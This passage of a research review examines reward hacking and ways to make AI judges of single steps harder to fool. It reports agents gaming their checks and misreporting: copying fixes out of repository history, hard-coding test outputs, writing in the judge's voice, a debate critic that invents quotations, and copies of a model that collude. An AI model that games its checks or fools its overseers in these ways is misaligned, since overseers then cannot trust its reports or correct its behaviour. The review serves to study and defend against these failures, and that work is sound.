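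*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) offers a little evidence for Shah's curve. Five language models played series of ten Wordle games with the solution hidden where they could find it. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro learned to look it up, often after several honest games, and almost always kept doing so. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did. But the five models differ in much more than capability, and the game's rules, rather than a judge, decided the outcome of each whole game.

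By contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw stronger models game their tests less on the *SpecBench* benchmark. Agents built whole programs and could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined those features. The hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the more capable models passed more of the hidden ones, so their gaps were smaller, though even the strongest models had one.

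Capability explains most of this fall almost by definition, because passing the hidden tests requires working software. Most programs with a large gap contained no deliberate cheating. Their features worked separately but failed when combined, a mistake that better programmers make less often. This is a mild form of Daniel's mechanism, in which real skill replaces work that only looks finished. The fall is weaker evidence about whether a strong agent will cheat when cheating is rewarded.

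Hacking did sometimes earn a higher score. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher. No judge's opinion was involved, but an agent faces the same choice when an empty action wins more approval than its honest work.

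### From one model generation to the next

Reward hacking rose sharply and then fell sharply across successive commercial models. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 successful runs by AI agents, mostly on programming tasks. Automatic tests had graded the result of each run, and language models then read the whole run for evidence that the agent had deliberately bypassed the task. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark where agents repair real software, agents that hacked usually found the official repair in the project's stored history and copied it. The table gives the share of passed tasks on which the team confirmed a deliberate hack.

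| Developer | Earliest model compared | Next model compared | Most recent model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The rise fits Shah's claim. The newer models also hacked tasks that their predecessors had passed honestly. Fable 5 did this on 25 tasks, while its predecessor hacked only one task that Fable 5 passed honestly.

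The fall seems to fit the second half of Daniel's suggestion, in which honest work becomes the easier way to pass, but the results allow only a partial check. Fable 5.1 did not pass 13 of the 49 tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had hacked 12 of those 13. On these 12, copying the answer may have made up for a lack of ability. Fable 5.1 also passed 24 other tasks that Fable 5 had hacked, at least 20 of them without a confirmed hack. Fable 5 may well have been able to solve many of these honestly too.

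Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall to better alignment. The agents ran in different set-ups, and some may have had no access to the project's history or the internet, which would have left them nothing to copy. Results from Cursor, which makes a programming tool, show how much such details can matter. Cursor compared models' scores under standard conditions and stricter ones that block access to known fixes. It also found far more hacking in newer models, but no such increase in OpenAI's models, where Luo and colleagues had found the steepest rise. Cursor's own model had the largest difference between the two scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

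Impossible tasks help to separate capability from training. The online summary *Reward Hacking* reports figures from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On impossible programming problems, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45% of the time and the newer Mythos Preview 37.5%. When the prompt told them not to hack, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20%. On impossible tasks that required using a graphical interface, the same instruction reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%.

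No model can complete an impossible task honestly, so being better at the work can't explain these falls. A more likely cause is training that made the model more willing to admit failure or follow instructions. Capability could still have contributed if the stronger model more often recognised that the task was impossible or a test.

Training can also make exploits more common. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning after the initial training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. A new model generation usually brings both more capability and different training, so we can't separate their effects using only a trend across generations.

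These comparisons also involve automatic tests and whole runs, so they are only indirect evidence about a judge who scores single steps. Such a judge would at least see the command that opened the project's history. Whether she marked it down would depend on whether she knew what the history contained, since reading old changes is also normal when repairing software.

A cleaner test would run older and newer models in identical environments where they can access the answer, on some tasks that the models can solve and some that they can't. Capability would be the likely reason if the newer models hacked less only on the solvable tasks, but training would be the likelier reason if they hacked less on both.

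## Ways to make a judge of single actions harder to fool

Developers can try to improve the judge, since they can't count on rising capability to end judge hacking. Most proposals for improving judges of single actions come from Farquhar and colleagues or from readers of their post. Each proposal removes one kind of mistake the judge makes, but several give the agent something new to exploit.

### Showing the judge the immediate result

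An overseer who scores a click before it happens has to guess both what the click will do and how much that will help. In a comment on the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended showing the overseer the page that opens, so that she only has to guess how much it helps. She might give the mailing-list banner 0.9 based on its label but 0.1 once she sees that it opens a form asking for an email address, which leaves "Book" with the highest score, 0.8.

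Showing the overseer an action's immediate result is an exception to the post's general rule that approval must not depend on real consequences. Shah thought it seemed safe because the agent's later actions don't affect what the overseer sees. If the agent types an invented confirmation number into its notes, the immediate result is a notes file containing that number. The file looks no more useful than the typing did, because the agent hasn't yet written the fraudulent report that would make the number useful.

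The exception matters more when steps are large, because the immediate result of a month's work is most of the outcome. It helps less when the agent can write the result itself. A coding agent can run its tests and show the overseer what happened, or it can run a command that prints "all tests passed". An overseer who believes whatever appears on the screen will prefer the fake result to a real test that fails. She needs to see something the agent can't write to, such as the restaurant's own page.

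One reader suggested that the overseer could also undo an action whose result looks bad. This would save the agent some wasted clicks and stop some mistakes from ruining a task, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

### Six ways to construct approval

An overseer who sees one page ahead still can't tell whether a booking will succeed, so designers may want to show the overseer more. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The methods differ in who finishes the task after the action and in whether anyone observes the result.

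The table applies all six to the invented confirmation number, assuming the final reward still comes from the automatic judge that checks only for a matching number in the notes.

| How the overseer arrives at a score | Score for typing the invented number |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | Low, because the number wouldn't help her book a table |
| She predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without watching it | Low, because she sees no use for the number |
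| She asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | High if the traders foresee full marks and she sees only their forecast |
| She finishes the task herself in a simulator or in reality, and uses the reward she gets | High if she finds the number, assumes the table is booked and reports it |
| She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | High if the simulator includes the notes and the automatic judge |
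| She lets the agent finish the real task and assigns credit from the final reward | High, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

If the overseer imagines finishing the task herself, she approves only of actions she could use. Suppose the agent opens the booking pages of 400 restaurants at once. The agent could read them all in a minute, but she couldn't, so the action would get a low score. Farquhar and colleagues consider this approach too restrictive in most cases, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out.

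Multi-step hacking reappears in the lower rows of the table because a hack is rewarded at the end of the task. Any procedure that credits an early action with the final reward also credits it with the reward for the hack, whether that reward is observed or accurately forecast. If approval equals γ · E[V(s′)], where V counts the flawed automatic reward, then MONA's formula becomes the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning.

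Having the overseer finish the task herself is a partial safeguard, because she won't knowingly commit the fraud. But the agent can nudge her into committing it without realizing, much as the agent in the loan experiment learned to steer the frozen model that supplied its score. A simulator is also a partial safeguard, because the agent gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

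Using outcomes corrects some mistakes about how useful an action is. If the overseer finishes the task after a click on the banner, she will probably notice that the click didn't help, whereas an overseer who only imagines the rest may overrate the banner indefinitely. But Farquhar and colleagues expect that relying more on outcomes will generally lower safety as well as raise the observed reward. They leave finding the best balance in realistic tasks to future work.

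Lindner told Filan that even a detailed simulation has an advantage over real experience, because the person judging it hasn't been affected yet. In Filan's story, an AI uses a chemical to make people woozy and content. Someone who has taken the chemical will approve of it, but someone who watches a simulation of herself taking it and then approving might become suspicious. Filan answered that she might be equally suspicious of a strange business plan that the simulator correctly predicts will succeed, and that the agent would then perform worse.

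### Judges that are copies of the agent

All of these constructions need an overseer who can keep up with the agent. Daniel suggested using copies of the agent that get longer to think, so that the judge improves whenever the agent does. He was referring to Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person works on a question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the developer trains the next model to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model then help the person with the next round.

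Giving a copy of the agent extra time to judge an action helps it catch mistakes the agent makes through haste. It helps much less with mistakes that come from a false belief, because the copy has the same belief. Suppose 8 in 100 of the agent's actions are useless because it was hasty, and 2 in 100 because it wrongly believes that the banner makes bookings. If the copy catches 90% of the hasty mistakes and none of the others, it accepts 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 useless actions per 100. With enough time to catch 99% of the hasty ones, it still accepts 2.08. Nearly all of those come from the false belief, and training reinforces persistent mistakes of this kind.

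A judge that is a copy of the agent may also prefer work like its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of language-model judges. Panickssery and colleagues documented this preference in 2024.

This preference might do less harm under MONA than it seems to, because the agent produces all the actions the judge compares, and a bias that raises every score equally doesn't change their order. But if the judge prefers actions that most resemble what it would do itself, it will mark down an unfamiliar good action and reinforce a familiar mediocre one.

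Biddulph thought that using copies of the agent would probably make sense "unless we're worried this would lead to them colluding". A model could collude deliberately, by recognising its own work and inflating the score. Collusion could also be unintentional. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent learned to read its own slanted summaries better than the frozen model could. A copy of that agent serving as judge could read them too, and might either report the slant or find those summaries more convincing.

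A developer can reduce these risks by using a different model as the judge, or a copy of the agent from before training began. But that judge won't improve along with the agent, which was the reason for using copies. Zhou's experiment, in which models came to fool themselves, suggests that even a judge that does improve with the agent can be fooled.

### Debating each step

Biddulph proposes having the judge hear arguments against an action as well as for it. A human rater sees a problem, its intended solution, the agent's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. AI debaters argue over which step is better until the rater is convinced. The developer trains a judge model to imitate the rater's choices, trains the debaters to convince the judge, and uses the judge to produce the approval score.

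Debate is meant to help with mistakes that come from too much context. A rater can't read a million tokens of reasoning, but a debater can point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier. The rater can check that by reading two sentences. A debater could also have told the players in Wauters's game which script "npm run analyze" would run. A debater can also defend a step that looks bad, for instance by explaining that it contains an error but still brings the agent closer to the answer.

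Under Biddulph's rule, raters mark down leaps they can't follow. This makes it harder for the agent to pass off a bad step as a difficult one, but it also slows the agent down.

The debaters add a new risk because their training rewards them for winning. Each time, one of them has to argue for the worse step, and a persuasive falsehood helps it more than the truth does. The proposal therefore depends on true criticisms being easier to make convincing than false ones.

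### A test of debate during training

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a judge harder to hack. They used math problems similar to those in the AIME competition so they could measure the judge's mistakes against the correct answers. The agent was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself.

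In the baseline, the agent wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same agent also played a critic, who saw the solution and wrote a short reply to it. The judge then read both. The team sampled the judge's verdict eight times, and if a share r of the verdicts favoured the solution,

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

with penalties for bad formatting or for going over the word limit. Neither role received a reward based on the correct answer.

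| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45), though this figure is rough because the last row comes from a single training run. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's verdicts also remained about as closely related to the truth as they were before the peak. A developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so it matters a great deal that training past the peak does little harm.

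The agents trained without a critic had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the opponent. About 90% of their solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. These tricks didn't take hold in the debate version, though its solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

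Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The agent hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge and a critic alone. The solver's reply made no difference with the stronger judge.

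However, the debates with the weakened judge were dishonest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Even with the stronger judge, the critic stopped admitting when solutions were correct. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward went up only when the judge rejected the solution. Biddulph's debaters would face the same pressure.

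Without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver.

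The judge in these experiments scored whole answers, not steps, and so had to decide whether the final answer was right. A flaw in the reasoning doesn't settle that. Debate over single steps might be easier in this respect, because the judge could mark down a flawed step without working out the rest.

Other results from the same paper are less encouraging for Biddulph's version. When the judge chose between two solutions without a debate, as his rater chooses between two steps, the agent hacked it faster than it hacked a judge that assessed one solution at a time. When the agent had to lay out its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. This didn't test step-by-step approval, because the judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, but it suggests that dividing work into small pieces doesn't by itself make a judge harder to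 fool.

The team also used the correct answers to train a critic to lead the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although a model trained on the same problems to give verdicts directly learned to do it well. Knowing the truth seems to be quite a different skill from getting a weaker judge to accept it.

### Keeping people involved and retraining the judge

A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. Biddulph wanted the human to keep rating new steps as the agent improved, so that the judge would learn about new ways of fooling it after the agent found them.

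How quickly this works depends on how common a trick has become. If people check 200 random steps a day and a trick appears in 0.1% of steps, they have an 18% chance of seeing it on a given day (1 − 0.999^200). At 1% the chance is 87%, and at 10% they will almost certainly see it. Developers can do better by checking the steps with the highest approval, since a successful trick will be more common among them. But people can correct only the tricks they recognise. If a trick fools them too, retraining teaches the judge to approve of it with more confidence.

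The judge's training signal also matters. One commenter on the MONA post proposed that a strong, untrusted model advise a weaker, trusted one, which would learn which advice works. Another objected that if the weaker model learns from success at the task, it will learn to always accept the advice and will no longer restrain the stronger model. The first commenter hoped that a small amount of such training would leave the weaker model's judgement mostly intact, but nobody in the discussion could say how much would be safe. A MONA judge has the same problem if the developer retrains it on how tasks turned out, because the judge's scores then carry the final reward back to early actions. New human ratings of individual steps avoid this as long as the raters don't know the outcome.

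Rewriting a judge's instructions is easier than collecting new ratings, but it may achieve little. Wahi describes several months of running systems in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise a score. One judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories on a five-point scale, and at first its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 46.3% of the time. Through four rounds of stricter definitions, new rules and added checks, agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Then Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score, without changing the criteria, and agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more directories, from a single run, but the change takes almost no effort.

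Retraining also spreads any mistakes in the ratings. In one of Wahi's systems for reviewing contracts, a software bug had labelled an agreement compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and was marked wrong. The optimising model then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the score.

### Performance on tasks kept out of training

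To find out whether any of these methods works, a developer needs a measure of success that neither the agent nor the judge has learned from. For the booking agent, the developer could call restaurants and ask whether they are holding a table. Checking every practice booking this way is impractical, but the developer could check 200 of them.

Suppose average approval rises from 0.60 to 0.85 during training while the share of real bookings rises only from 55% to 57%. The growing gap between them is the warning sign. We can learn little from the initial gap, because the judge may always have been strict or generous. If real bookings had risen to 80%, the higher approval would mostly have been deserved.

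The new tasks need a measure of success independent of the judge, as well as new content. Approval can rise on tasks the agent has never seen, because a trick that fools the judge on one problem often works on the next. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for correct answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem than the mathematics does. A developer who looked only at approval on new problems would therefore have seen it rise steadily.

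Wahi reports a failure of this kind in a contract-review agent. The judge compared the agent's explanations with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimising model instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

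Judges need the same check. Wahi tuned the code-quality judge on a subset of 15 directories until it agreed with the human ratings on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, the same instructions achieved 51.9%. If the 15 directories are part of the 54, the judge matched 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Wahi gives the size of the subset as 10 in one place, which would make it 20 of 44, or 45%.)

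Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39. The judge's ratings may have differed from that model's in cases where they would have matched the engineers' ratings. Wahi acknowledges this weakness, which human ratings for every directory would have avoided. Even so, a developer who had looked only at the tuning subset would have trusted the judge far too much.

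Small held-out sets can miss a widening gap. With a success rate near 55%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3.5 percentage points in a typical sample of 200 bookings, and by about 11 points in a typical sample of 19 tasks. In Wahi's largest suite, the success rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The similarity is reassuring, but the held-out rise amounts to two extra successes.

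Wahi also recommends planting a case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a faulty test that accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that passed it had read the stored answers. They scored 100% on the suite, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to the files. A developer could test a judge of single actions similarly by including polished steps that are known to be useless and checking whether the judge's approval of them rises as it is retrained.

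Held-out tasks stay informative only while nobody optimises against them. If a developer tries twenty versions of a judge and keeps the one whose agent books the most tables in the held-out set, the developer has tuned the judge on that set and needs new booking tasks to find out how good the agent is.
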